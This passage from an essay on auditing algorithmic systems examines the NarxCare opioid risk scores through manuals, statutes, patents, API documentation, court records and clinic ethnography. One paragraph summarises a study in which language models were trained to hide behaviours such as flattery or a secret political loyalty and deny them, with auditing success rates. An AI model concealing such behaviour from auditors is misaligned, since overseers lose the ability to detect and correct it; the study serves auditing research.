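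Even a fair agreement leaves readers with conclusions they can't check. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable argument for giving evaluators access, and METR will publish its results. But the public will have to trust METR's account of the confidential evidence, whereas anyone who doubts an analysis of the NarxCare manual can check it against the manual.

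Inside access to a model can also be less useful than it sounds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model. It identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the investigated model to continue. None of the tools that read or altered the models' internal values did as well, and one reduced the rate to 22.3 percent.

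These results could change with better tools or a more capable agent. They also don't cover outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data, which would probably have revealed the planted behaviors. But they count against the assumption that an auditor who can see inside a model will understand it better. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests have the advantage of measuring what the system does in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

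The last objection is that auditors who get access to a model tend to study the model, while the harm may come from what surrounds it. Supporters of access acknowledge this problem. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system by one component, and they want auditors to examine the company's organization as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model. This argument is sound, even though Apollo Research is an evaluator that wants this kind of access for itself.

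However, much of what surrounds a model like NarxCare's is also outside the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behavior that does not appear in controlled tests. An auditor inside Bamboo Health could read every line of code and still not know how doctors interpret a score of 000.

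## Do manuals, laws and testimony describe what people do?

The three views differ first on how doctors interpret a score. People who think public documents are enough expect manuals, laws and workflows to describe most of what users do. Supporters of outside tests and supporters of inside access doubt this.

Ergonomists, who study people at work, distinguish between work as prescribed and work as done. Prescribed work is the work set out in rules, manuals and managers' instructions. The distinction goes back to French-language ergonomics of the 1950s, and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel later made it familiar in English as "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done". The two differ even when workers are competent and careful, because nobody who writes a procedure can foresee every case and the people following it are often short of time. Departures from procedure can cause or prevent accidents.

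A control structure built from documents is a model of prescribed work. Someone who has only a manual can't compare it with what people do. ISMP Canada's investigators could compare the written procedures for the chemotherapy pump with what the clinic's staff did because they spent part of their visit watching people work.

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and told a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she remembers the nurse practitioner replying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." A year earlier, in a *WIRED* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, NarxCare's vendor had insisted that its scores were not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. One patient's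 recollection doesn't show how often this happens, and the KFF article doesn't include the hospital's account, but her recollection is reason enough to keep such a refusal on the list of unsafe control actions.

### What NarxCare is for

Checking whether clinicians follow the instructions requires knowing what the instructions are. McElfresh and colleagues compared public documents on NarxCare in 2023 and found conflicting accounts of its purpose. Bamboo Health presented the Overdose Risk Score in marketing material as a way of "raising awareness" and not as a basis for clinical decisions, but it recommended specific steps for each range of scores in its user guides. None of the documents named the outcome the product was supposed to change, such as the number of overdoses or referrals to pain specialists.

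A doctor who treats the score as an instruction is therefore misusing the product according to the marketing, but may be following the guides. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that a clinical evaluation could measure whether clinicians follow the manufacturer's guidelines, but that would be difficult while the guidelines conflict.

Accounts of the score's inputs also conflict. In promotional material quoted by *WIRED* in 2021, the company wrote that its model might draw on insurance claims, health records, ambulance data and criminal justice data. The law professor Jennifer Oliva relied on such statements in *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), where she argues that the scores probably discriminate against women, racial minorities and poor patients. Her list of likely inputs includes criminal history, sexual trauma and the distance a patient travels for treatment. But in the 2023 manual, all nine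 inputs to the Overdose Risk Score come from the prescription database.

The promotional material may have described a plan, or a product that some customers could have ordered. The manual deserves more weight because it is later and much more specific. An analyst should still record the older statement with its date, since it might explain a refusal in 2021. Part of Oliva's argument still holds after the correction, because the manual includes the number of prescribers, and patients with complicated illnesses tend to have more prescribers.

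Researchers can miss a better source that is already public. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) says the algorithm's factors and their weights are unavailable to the public, and still mentions criminal records and financial information as possible inputs. By then, the manual, which lists the inputs and their approximate weights, had been on a state website for about a year.

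### How many states use it

Published counts of the states that use NarxCare range from eight to nearly all of them, although the number should be easy to establish.

| Published | Count | Where it comes from | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | At least 8 states | *WIRED*, reproduced by the AI Incident Database | States that had signed up for the risk algorithm |
| 2022 | 27 of 51 jurisdictions | Jatho and colleagues' informal search | Places with public evidence of a score from any vendor |
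| 2023 | More than 40 states and territories | KFF Health News | Databases that run on Bamboo Health's technology |
| 2023 | 44 of 54 programs | McElfresh and colleagues, from Bamboo Health's website | Programs that use NarxCare |
| 2025 | 52 of 54 programs | Kabella and colleagues, from Bamboo Health's annual report | Programs that have adopted NarxCare |
| 2026 | Over 20 states | Wang and colleagues, from a paper of 2023 | States whose database includes NarxCare statewide |

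The 54 programs are those of the 50 states and four territories. KFF Health News explains that a state can run its prescription database on Bamboo Health's technology, and that NarxCare is a separate set of tools that can use the data. A state could therefore be a Bamboo Health customer without showing anyone a score. This would explain why counts from the same year differ by a factor of two, and some of the 44 programs may have had only the database.

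McElfresh and colleagues also repeat a claim from Bamboo Health's website that all 50 states use NarxCare. Both their numbers can be right only if hospitals or pharmacies use NarxCare in states whose programs do not. That is possible, because the company told KFF Health News that hundreds of healthcare facilities and five of the six largest pharmacy retailers used it.

The newest count is also misleading, because its source is from 2023. Wang and colleagues write that NarxCare is "currently" part of the database in over 20 states, but this is not evidence that use has fallen since Bamboo Health reported 52 programs. Some of the rise from 44 to 52 may be real growth.

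None of these counts shows how many prescribers see a score, which a hazard analyst needs to know. An outsider would do better to ask each program which scores appear when a doctor opens a patient's record.

### What a statute proves

Kabella and colleagues count 48 jurisdictions that require clinicians, pharmacists or both to check the prescription database. These laws don't prove that anyone actually checks it.

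People may also do more than the law requires. Idaho's statute does not require pharmacists to check the database, but most of the largest pharmacy chains require their pharmacists to use a risk score. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, an article for patients with chronic pain, points out that a pharmacy or an insurer can use the score to refuse a prescription that a doctor has already decided to write. An analyst who drew the control structure from the statute alone would miss this second point at which a prescription can be refused.

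Laws are better evidence of the pressure people are under than of what they do. Oliva notes that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, uses the same databases to decide which prescribers to investigate. Doctors it considers overprescribers can lose their licence to prescribe these drugs or go to prison. Because of this risk, and because most states require doctors to look at the data, Oliva doubts that doctors rely on the scores voluntarily.

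She illustrates this with an invented patient, an Army veteran with a painful bowel disease. Hydrocodone, an opioid, controls her symptoms until her doctor comes under investigation and stops prescribing it. Other doctors turn her away, and within a week she cannot get out of bed. An analyst could write this loss scenario without visiting a clinic, because the law establishes both the doctor's duty to look and the penalties a doctor might fear. But the analyst could not learn from the law how many doctors respond by dropping patients.

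Some official documents describe practice, usually because somebody has already studied it or complained. According to KFF Health News, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised clinicians to consult the prescription databases before prescribing pain medication, but warned that proprietary risk scores could produce biased results and acknowledged that practices had dismissed patients because of information in the databases. The acknowledgment is better evidence of what clinicians do than a statute, but it concerns the databases in general and doesn't give a rate of dismissals for NarxCare.

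### The petitions to the FDA

A product's legal status determines which records about it exist. Leveson and Turner could draw on FDA correspondence about the Therac-25 because it was a medical device. The FDA has not reviewed NarxCare as a medical device, so outsiders have no comparable file to request.

The Center for U.S. Policy, an advocacy group, tried to change this by petitioning the FDA on May 1, 2023, according to *CDRH Petitions*, the agency's list of device petitions. The group asked the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, which would mean that Bamboo Health was selling it in breach of device law. It also asked for a warning letter and a mandatory recall.

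According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), the group argued that NarxCare counts as a device because it helps clinicians decide whether a patient should get painkillers. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist and one of the petitioners, told Anson that doctors need to know what goes into a score before they can override it. He could find no public information about the inputs. The manual that lists them is dated four months after the petition.

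The FDA rejected the petition on July 21, 2023, because the request was "not within the scope" of its petition process, so it did not decide whether NarxCare is a device. On March 11, 2025, the Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with chronic pain, asked the agency to classify and regulate the product as software that is itself a medical device. At the end of April 2026, the FDA's list still showed no response.

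The legal status of the Overdose Risk Score depends on whether it qualifies for an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, on conditions that the FDA interprets in published guidance. One condition is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. Wang and colleagues, citing the 2026 edition of the guidance, report that software giving a risk score for a disease or condition does not qualify. On that reading, the Overdose Risk Score appears to be a device function.

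Yet Wang and colleagues also describe tools like NarxCare as outside the current definition of software as a medical device. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about what the FDA has written and the second is about what it has done. In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found that the agency had not enforced its guidance on such software. Wang and colleagues discuss the 2022 edition and do not say whether the passage on risk scores changed, so anyone relying on that passage should check the current text.

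The exemption is another reason to be careful with a vendor's description of its product's purpose. Wang and colleagues mention reports that some developers have designed their tools to stay below regulatory thresholds, though they do not accuse Bamboo Health of this. A vendor may use a phrase such as "raising awareness" to support its legal position as well as to describe how the product is used, so the phrase is weak evidence of what doctors do with the score.

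Regulation would give outsiders better documents. The FDA's framework for medical software begins with a statement of which decisions a tool should influence and how it should affect patients. Such a statement would resolve the conflict between NarxCare's marketing and its user guides. Wang and colleagues compare NarxCare with the Apple Watch, which the FDA cleared in 2018 to detect irregular heart rhythms. Apple supplied large clinical studies, descriptions of its data, and results for different demographic groups. With similar documents for NarxCare, outsiders could answer many questions about its score, but even a regulator would learn of a wrongful refusal only if someone reported it.

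### What the litigation archive contains

Lawsuits can force companies to release documents they never meant to publish. The Opioid Industry Documents Archive, run by the University of California, San Francisco, and Johns Hopkins University, held more than 3.1 million such documents in July 2024. Kabella and colleagues searched it for six months, starting with terms such as "NarxScore" and adding names they came across, including those of the product's inventor and earlier owners. They found 48 relevant documents from 2009 to 2022 and used the 20 that revealed motives or decisions missing from press coverage.

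One public source is the transcript of an opioid trial involving pharmacies in Ohio. In testimony from November 2021, a senior pharmacy director was concerned that pharmacists might make "knee-jerk" decisions based only on the score and treat it as the deciding factor in whether to fill a prescription. The witness knew how pharmacies work, so the testimony supports the suspicion that the manual's "sole justification" warning, which nobody seems to enforce, is not enough.

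The testimony is still a statement about what pharmacists might do. Lawyers who want to win choose the questions a witness answers. Under the Idaho model, an analyst can use the testimony to change the unsafe action from "assumed" to "inferred", with a named source for the inference. To call the action "stated", the analyst would need a record of a pharmacist who did it.

Most of Kabella and colleagues' findings concern how NarxCare spread. In January 2017, Virginia's governor announced a $3.1 million grant from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, to connect health-record systems to the state's database through NarxCare. That year, an alliance of technology companies, medical associations, patient groups and opioid companies promoted a national alert system based on NarxCheck, an earlier name for the product. The alliance's industry members met the FDA in March and asked it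 to require this kind of risk assessment.

A later bill, the ALERT Act, would have gone further by having the FDA require manufacturers to supply controlled drugs only to pharmacies and healthcare providers that took part in an alert system. A pharmacy that didn't take part would have had no opioids to dispense, even to patients who needed them. The bill had not passed by 2024, so this requirement does not belong in a model of the current system. But it shows that a regulator's decision, not just a doctor's, could lead to under-treatment, which an analyst would be unlikely to find from a user manual alone.

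Kabella and colleagues argue that tools like NarxCare serve the opioid industry by presenting the crisis as the fault of individual patients and doctors. The documents they cite are good evidence that manufacturers and distributors wanted such tools and helped pay for them, but weaker evidence of the product's effect, because what a company hopes a score will do doesn't establish how doctors use it.

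The archive also covers some companies much better than others. Companies that were not sued over opioids did not have to release anything, and some documents are partly redacted to protect trade secrets. Many of the emails and agendas come from the files of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer, so Bamboo Health appears mainly as other companies saw it. None of the documents that Kabella and colleagues describe records what a clinician decided about a particular patient after seeing a score.

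### What researchers found in clinics

*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (September 2026) comes closest to describing how people actually do the work. It is an ethnography, a study based on first-hand contact with the people it describes. The researchers interviewed clinicians, observed clinics, went through NarxCare's screens and analyzed documents about it.

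Their most important finding concerns the doctors. In the manual, the person at risk is the patient, and the doctor is someone who receives information. The ethnographers found that doctors were also at risk, because their reputations and careers depended on the scores of the patients they treated. They call this a logic of contagion. In STPA terms it is a hazard that the manual does not suggest:

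> A prescriber's professional standing depends on the scores of the patients they accept.

The losses include the doctor's livelihood and the care of patients whom other doctors then avoid.

Individual cases make the fear understandable. Webster told Anson that investigators had accused a doctor of improper prescribing "totally based on a risk score", although Webster thought the patient records did not justify the accusation. KFF Health News reports that police and federal agents raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist in Michigan, in 2016. He lost his licence the next year and faced criminal charges from 2018 until a jury acquitted him of all of them. Pompy believes that systems for tracking prescriptions played a part in the case. The article does not establish that NarxCare did, but other doctors may still suspect it.

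This finding changes the remedy more than the list of unsafe actions. The Idaho example already included a prescriber who ends a long-term opioid prescription while the patient is physically dependent on the drug. If the doctor does so because they misunderstand the score, a clearer screen could help. But neither a better screen nor another warning in the manual will reassure a doctor who understands the score and fears an investigation. In that case, the change would have to come from the agencies that judge doctors by their patients' data.

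A second problem is that the product gives clinicians one number that combines the danger of an overdose, the doctor's liability and harm to society, which the ethnographers call an amalgamated risk. Bamboo Health's manual, by contrast, defines each score separately, with its own inputs and range. These concerns call for different responses. A patient who might overdose may need naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. A doctor worried about liability may want to keep better notes or avoid treating the patient. Someone who sees only a high number could respond to the wrong concern and believe the patient is now safer.

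The ethnographers found that clinicians' own ideas of safety kept the product from fully turning them into enforcers. Some clinicians refused the scores, some anticipated them, and some "domesticated" them by fitting them into their own way of working, but none of them escaped the scores completely. In practice, the score is therefore more than "feedback, by intended use", as the Idaho model labels it, but less than a "command".

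Anticipation is especially hard to detect from records. A doctor could avoid starting a patient on a suitable drug because it would later raise the patient's score. The state's log would show an ordinary search or none at all, and the score would stay low. An outside test of the score's accuracy would also miss the harm, because in the data the patient would look like someone who had never needed the drug.

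When documents don't record how often people do something, ethnography cannot establish it either. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Daniel Wolfe on the Dangers of Algorithmic Prescriptions*, Wolfe says that many doctors use the score as a pretext for reducing or stopping pain medication. Interviews and observation make it credible that some doctors do this, but showing that many do would require a survey or patient records.

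Jatho and colleagues inferred, without visiting a clinic, that doctors had a reason to drop patients with high scores. The ethnography supports that inference with evidence from practice. It also documents the resistance, which they could not have predicted from the rules. The study needed only the cooperation of clinicians, not access to Bamboo Health's code or staff.

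## Do patents and API documentation describe the system that runs?

The three views also differ on how much technical documents reveal about the program. Jatho and colleagues used patents and API documentation in their face-recognition study and considered their sources sufficient. Critics can correctly object that a patent may describe a program nobody built, and that API documentation covers only a program's inputs and outputs. But a patent can expose a mistake in a manual, and a hazard analyst often needs to know exactly what the program outputs.

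### The parts of a patent

The formula for the Narx Scores comes from James Huizenga, a doctor in Ohio. His *Method, system, and computer program product for determining a narcotics use indicator* (2014) is a US patent on a three-digit score calculated from a prescription database, and Kabella and colleagues identify it as the patent on NarxCare. According to *Predicting Drug Diversion*, a law journal article, the patent passed from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy to Appriss in 2015. The article calls the algorithm a "black box" just before mentioning the patent, although the patent explains the calculation step by step.

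A patent's claims, the numbered sentences at its end, define what the owner can stop others from doing. The first claim is usually broad. Huizenga's first claim covers almost any program that ranks a patient's drug use and prescribers against other people's, gives at least one of those ranks a weight, and produces a number. Later claims add conditions. Claim 23 requires the weight for opioid dose to be at least twice the weight for overlapping prescriptions. A product can fall under a broad claim without fitting a narrow one, so claims are poor evidence of how any particular product works.

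A patent's description has to explain how to make and use the invention, and it contains most of the technical detail. It usually presents several versions, called embodiments. The phrase "in another embodiment" introduces a variation that the inventor has thought of but may never have chosen for a product.

Huizenga filed a provisional application on September 17, 2010 and the full application on September 16, 2011. The patent office granted the patent on April 1, 2014. Applicants cannot add new technical content after filing, so the description shows what Huizenga had worked out by September 2011. The claims may be more recent, because applicants often change them while the office examines the application.

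A patent does not show that anyone built the invention. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) discusses the legal doctrine that lets inventors patent something they have never physically made. A company can also keep a patent on a design it has stopped using.

### Experiments that nobody performed

Patents can contain results of experiments that never took place. US rules allow these "prophetic examples" if the drafter writes them in the present or future tense and keeps the past tense for work actually done. One patent granted in 2011 describes a fictional 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumor is smaller after he takes a plant extract for three years. The extract has proved extremely toxic in real experiments.

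Freilich used a program that applied the rule on tenses to count prophetic examples in 2,214,558 chemistry and biology patents and applications. In the granted patents, 17 percent of the examples were prophetic. Of the granted patents with a separate examples section, 30 percent had at least one prophetic example and 6 percent had only prophetic examples. A patent agent checked 100 of the program's classifications and found nine mistakes. In six of them, the program had classified a prophetic example as real, so the true share of prophetic examples may be somewhat higher.

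Readers seldom seem to notice that prophetic examples are hypothetical. Freilich checked one scientific article citing each of 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples. Ninety-nine of the articles did not make clear that the cited work was hypothetical. Their authors may not all have been misled, since a scientist can cite a patent for an idea without believing that anyone tested it. But in a separate sample of 1,000 prophetic examples, 41 percent included detailed results, generally numbers, which a reader would naturally take for data. Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, another law professor, want the patent office to require clear labels, a proposal set out in Written Description's *USPTO should require prophetic examples to be clearly labeled to avoid confusion* (2019).

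The percentages do not apply to software. Freilich left computer patents out of the count because their drafters describe embodiments in the running text instead of in a separate section, though these embodiments are often prophetic too. Predictions are also more reliable in computing than in chemistry. A weighted average comes out the same whether or not anyone has programmed it, although a prediction that doctors will make better decisions with it is much less reliable.

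Huizenga's worked example mixes past and present tense, so the rule on tense doesn't show whether the sample patient existed. The ranks in the example are probably real. According to the patent, they come from data on at least five million patients, and Texas PMP's *Narx Score Tutorial*, a guide for users of the Texas prescription database, also describes a study of over five million patients.

### Huizenga's patent and the NarxCare manual

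An analyst with only the patent could draw a small part of NarxCare's control structure. Pharmacies report the drugs they dispense to a state database, which supplies the patient's record to the scoring program. The program compares the record with figures for a large population and shows the prescriber a score within five seconds. It may also store the score and a timestamp in the database. Huizenga's patent does not include a state administrator who sets thresholds, or anyone who checks what the prescriber does with the score.

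The table compares the patent's details with Bamboo Health's manual of November 2024.

| Element | Patent, filed 2011 | Manual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | One | Three Narx Scores and a separate Overdose Risk Score |
| Periods | 60, 180, 365 and 730 days | 2 months, 6 months, 1 year and 2 years |
| Weights in the worked example | Prescribers 1, pharmacies 1, opioid dose 4, other controlled drugs 1, overlaps 1 | Prescribers 1, pharmacies 1, opioid dose 3, sedative dose 1, overlaps 2 |
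| Last digit | All active prescriptions, with 9 for nine or more | Active prescriptions of one drug type; no rule for ten or more |
| Comparison group | At least five million patients | Patients in the same state's database |
| Optional inputs | Distance to pharmacies, number of earlier requests for the score, recent change in the score | None of these |
| Missing data | Not discussed | NarxCare does not calculate the score |

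The similarities are close enough to support the link between the patent and the product, but the weights differ enough to change patients' scores. The patent's sample patient scores 520 but would score 450 with the manual's weights and everything else unchanged. The manual's sample patient would go from 632 to 662 with the patent's weights. The manual's newer weights also fall outside claim 23, since 3 is less than twice 2, although they seem to fit the broader claim 18. Either the company changed the formula after 2011 or the product never used the weights in the patent.

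The patent's optional inputs could mislead an analyst further. The manual lists only four metrics for the Narx Scores, and requests for the score are not among them. In one embodiment of the patent, however, the score takes into account how often prescribers have requested it for a patient, compared with other patients. An analyst relying on that embodiment could infer a loss scenario in which a careful doctor checks the score at every visit, the checks raise it, and a pharmacist eventually refuses a patient whose medication has not changed. The analysis should include this scenario as a question for Bamboo Health, not as a finding about NarxCare.

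Distance is a similar case. Both *Dosing Discrimination* and the *WIRED* article reproduced by the AI Incident Database list the distance a patient travels among the things NarxCare considers. The description in Huizenga's patent includes an optional indicator for distance, but this shows only that the idea existed by 2011 and does not confirm the other two sources. Neither the patent's granted claims nor the manual's list of metrics mentions distance.

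The Huizenga patent also allows the program to go months or even years without updating its population figures. Bamboo Health does not give the age of its reference tables in the manual. If doctors prescribe fewer opioids than they did when the company made the tables, a patient who is now among the heaviest users could get too low a rank.

The patent helps to find errors in at least two places in the manual. The first version of the manual had a confused list of periods, which Bamboo Health later corrected, and Huizenga had listed the right ones twelve years earlier. The 2024 manual has a more serious inconsistency between its text and the reference table on the next page. In the text, a patient who received 1,050 MME in the last 60 days has a rank of 65, and one who received 4,800 MME has a rank of 90. The table's highest band, "120 or more", has a rank of only 26 for the same period. If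 NarxCare used that table, the manual's sample patient would have a narcotic score of 442 instead of 632.

The sample patient in Huizenga's patent received the equivalent of 450 mg of morphine in 60 days and had a rank of 51. That rank fits the manual's text but contradicts its table. The bands in the table look like daily doses, so Bamboo Health may have printed figures for a different measure. The patent also gives a weighted average as 52.29 when it should be 52.22. Both round to 52, but the error shows why readers should redo the arithmetic in any worked example.

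Finally, the patent is good evidence of what its inventor wanted the score to do. Huizenga explains that prescribers rarely used the state databases because they had to log in, wait for a report and then read up to ten pages. Only 17 percent of Ohio's prescribers had applied for access. A single number would let them "quickly assess" whether a patient was likely to use a drug correctly. Bamboo Health now describes the Narx Scores as summaries of exposure that prompt a closer look at the record. But Huizenga designed the number for doctors who found the record too much trouble to read. This makes it more plausible that a busy doctor who sees three zeros will not open the record, as the Idaho example assumes.

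### What API documentation can settle

API documentation shows the limits on what data a program can receive from the system. If the response has no field for the reason behind a score, a clinic's software cannot get the reason from that response to show the doctor. An analyst should look for the required inputs, outputs, error cases, default values and any measure of confidence.

For instance, one line of the face-recognition system's API documentation could settle whether the match threshold measures similarity or difference. The documentation could also give the default threshold. If the response includes a number for each candidate, the documentation should explain what that number means. An investigator who mistook a similarity of 0.95 for a 95 percent chance that two photographs show the same person would have a false process model.

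The nearest public equivalent of API documentation for NarxCare seems to be a Bamboo Health help page on the scores that a requesting system can receive. The page does not describe a measure of confidence or a separate error code. The value 000 stands for missing data. Programmers call this a sentinel value because it looks ordinary but has a special meaning.

Both notes on missing data in the 2024 manual give the score as three capital letters ("OOO"), while the help page gives three zeros ("000"). The letters are probably a typing error. If NarxCare did send letters, a clinic's software could distinguish a missing score from a zero, but a doctor looking at the screen could not. Software that expected digits might also reject the response. One sample response from the working interface would show which version the system sends.

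### Documentation of a different product

If analysts cannot find a product's API documentation, that of a similar or connected product may not be an adequate substitute. OneHealthPort's *Implementation Guide* covers access to Washington State's prescription database and includes Appriss Health in its list of terms. The requests it defines are for a patient's medication history, so it can help an analyst understand how prescription records reach a clinic, but it is not evidence of how NarxCare calculates or returns a score.

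Documentation of open-source software may also fail to describe the system that runs. For example, a face-recognition company might build its product on an open-source library. The library's documentation gives the default threshold, but the company may have changed that threshold, replaced the model or kept an old version of the library. The analyst first has to establish that the product uses the library and which version it uses. Jatho and colleagues write that they studied "open source API documentation", which could mean documentation of open-source software or documentation that anyone could read. Only documentation of the vendor's own interface would be direct evidence about its product.

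Documentation for a similar product can still suggest what to ask. The *CURES Information Exchange Web Service Implementation Guide* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) explains how other programs connect to California's prescription database. Its latest revision makes a patient's daily and total opioid doses text values instead of numbers. A program that compares text character by character would place a dose of 120 below a dose of 90, because 1 comes before 9. A clinic's warning for doses above 90 would then not appear for a patient on 120. Most programmers would convert the text to a number first, but anyone analyzing NarxCare could reasonably ask Bamboo Health how it sends the same figures.

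### Changes behind a stable interface

API documentation goes out of date, sometimes within weeks. The California guide records three revisions between October 1, 2024 and April 11, 2025. The second, made 23 days after the first, removed an item from the header that accompanies each message. An analyst who had saved the guide at the start of October would have had an outdated description by the end of the month.

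Adding data to an interface can cause problems even when everything already there still works. PioneerRx's *Rx Event API* (2016), which documents an interface for pharmacy software, warns that new data elements will appear over time and that outside programs should be able to handle them. A program could do this by ignoring any element it does not recognize, but it would then also ignore a new element that contained a safety warning.

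Changes to a model are harder to detect because they need not affect the interface. Bamboo Health's change log lists a new model for the Overdose Risk Score in December 2023. The score kept its name and its range of 0 to 999, so the same interface documentation could have been accurate before and after the change. But the new model uses age and gender, which the older one did not. In the 2024 manual, a 56-year-old man whose only listed prescription in the past year is for testosterone has a score of 320, and Bamboo Health names his age and gender as the reasons. A clinic whose software flagged every score above 300 might have started flagging such men without changing its code.

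The log gives the date of the manual's revision but not the date each state received the new model. API documentation would not normally show what a model learned from either.

Vendors present a stable interface as an advantage, and for a clinic it usually is. Appriss Health's *PMP Gateway Product Sheet* (2018) offers access to many states' databases through a single connection and promises that the company will manage any future changes a health system needs. This saves the clinic a good deal of programming, but it also gives staff less reason to look at what has changed. A hazard analyst should therefore ask for the model's version and the date it came into use, even when the interface hasn't changed.

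### Checking one source against another

Kabella and colleagues compared their findings from industry documents with company websites, patent texts and news articles. The table lists similar checks for the main types of public source.

| Source | Good evidence for | How it typically misleads | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating manual | What the product displays, and the inputs and formulas the vendor discloses | It describes intended use, and may contain errors or apply to another version | Other versions, the patent, current users |
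| Workflow or training document | The order in which staff are supposed to do a task | It leaves out shortcuts and unusual cases | Observation, interviews with staff |
| Patent | A design that someone had described by the filing date, and the inventor's aims | Optional versions look like features, and predicted results look like data | A later manual, a sample of the product's output |
| Law or regulation | Who must or may use the system, and the penalties | People may do less than it requires, or more | Logs of use, surveys, employers' policies |
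| Testimony | Facts and worries that a company would not publish | Witnesses have interests, and answer only what someone asks them | Internal documents from the same period |
| Other court records | Motives and decisions inside companies | They cover the companies that someone sued, and parts may be secret | Company websites and news reports of the time |
| API documentation | Inputs, outputs, error cases and default values | The model can change while the interface stays the same | A sample response, the change log, the vendor's release notes |
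| Marketing material | What the vendor promised, and when | Plans and optional extras look like standard features | The manual, a customer's contract |
| Press report or patient's account | The fact that someone reports a particular harm | It cannot show how often the harm happens, and may give only one side | Medical records, a survey, the institution's reply |

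## Which findings depend on what is hidden

The three views differ most on claims about the model itself, such as what its developers trained it to predict. An outsider who gets one of these claims wrong can build a long chain of hazards on the mistake. The 2022 study of prescription scores allows a check, because it was done without access to a model and NarxCare's vendor has since published a good deal about its own. The manuals the study cites cover NarxCare, so that is the obvious product to compare with the study's composite.

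### The claim about drug diversion

States adopted the scores to save lives, but Jatho and colleagues concluded that the model's objective was to minimize drug diversion. This is a claim about which quantity training minimizes, so for any given score it is either true or false.

That claim is false for the Narx Scores, because nobody trained them. They are weighted averages of ranks, which, like the body mass index, have no objective function.

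It is also false of the Overdose Risk Score, which the developers trained to distinguish people who had died of an unintentional overdose from people who had not. A patient who sells his pills and stays alive belongs to the second group, so in training he counts as someone who should score low.

All of this was public in 2022. Appriss' *Requestor User Support Manual* (2021), written for Indiana, describes a score derived from more than 5,000 unintentional overdose deaths. Appriss declined to give the current variables and weights but stated the outcome. The team cited an earlier edition of the manual. Texas PMP's *Overdose Risk Score*, an undated tutorial, also describes the score as representing the risk of overdose death and traces it to deaths in Ohio in 2014.

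The 2023 paper makes contradictory statements about the model's target. Jatho and colleagues quote the manuals' phrase "predictive of unintentional overdose death" and say it helped them understand what the model optimizes, but a page later they give the target as drug diversion.

They may have assumed that the scores serve the same purpose as the databases. The Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Texas Prescription Monitoring Program* presents the state's program as a tool against diversion. The vendor's marketing may have contributed to this assumption. *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) equates higher Narx Scores with "higher risk and misuse", and Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* promotes the narcotic score as a measure of opioid misuse.

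The association is partly right. Half the weight of a Narx Score goes to the dose and half to what Appriss calls "behaviors", meaning the number of prescribers and pharmacies and the overlaps between prescriptions. An investigator looking for someone who collects drugs from several doctors would check the same things. But this describes the inputs to the Narx Score formula and does not apply to the Overdose Risk Score's training.

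### What survives of it

The team's conclusion that the system could increase deaths is better supported than its premise. They argued that patients who lose a legal supply may turn to a more dangerous one, which can happen whatever the training target was. Even a model trained on overdose deaths can identify only which patients resemble people who died, not what would have kept those people alive.

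In its 2021 manual, Appriss treated an Overdose Risk Score of 650 as roughly equivalent to a daily opioid dose of 90 mg of morphine, and suggested considering a lower dose, among other steps, for patients who scored above 650. In one state's data, 1,008 patients at the 90 mg level had died of an overdose and 162,231 had not, a ratio of about 1 to 161. A doctor who reduced the dose of everyone at that level would mostly be reducing it for people who were not going to die of an overdose.

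Reducing a patient's opioids could also do harm. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) cites research linking stopping a long-term opioid prescription without effective alternative care to nearly triple the risk of overdose death. Doctors may be more likely to stop prescriptions for patients who are already in danger, so stopping may not explain the whole increase. The association is still enough to keep the team's conclusion as a possibility.

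Later disclosures add a better example. In the newer version of the score, a history of medication for opioid use disorder carries 30.41 percent of the weight. Two of the main medications, methadone and buprenorphine, also count towards the second-largest input, high-risk prescriptions, which carries 18.92 percent. These medications are good evidence of past addiction, so they help identify people who died, but they also protect patients. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Non-Fatal Drug Overdose Indicator*, a guide for users of that state's database, associates such medication with a lower risk of non-fatal overdose.

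A doctor could easily take a large contribution to the score for a danger caused by the drug:

> The prescriber (controller) ends a buprenorphine prescription (action) too soon (type), while it is keeping a patient's opioid addiction under control (context) [H-2, H-7].

Bamboo Health says the display shows whether the patient had such medication in the most recent year, so a patient who quit treatment could have a lower score a year later.

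Bamboo Health has changed its wording more than it has changed the model's target. Its 2022 product sheet, *NarxCare*, has a section headed "Predictive risk scores". In the 2023 manual, the company calls the score an indicator of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death. In the 2024 manual, it says the score "does not predict" such a death and only measures a correlation. Yet both manuals describe the same kind of model, trained on the same deaths. A hazard analyst should therefore record the training outcome and treat the word "predict" as a matter of presentation.

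### The other findings

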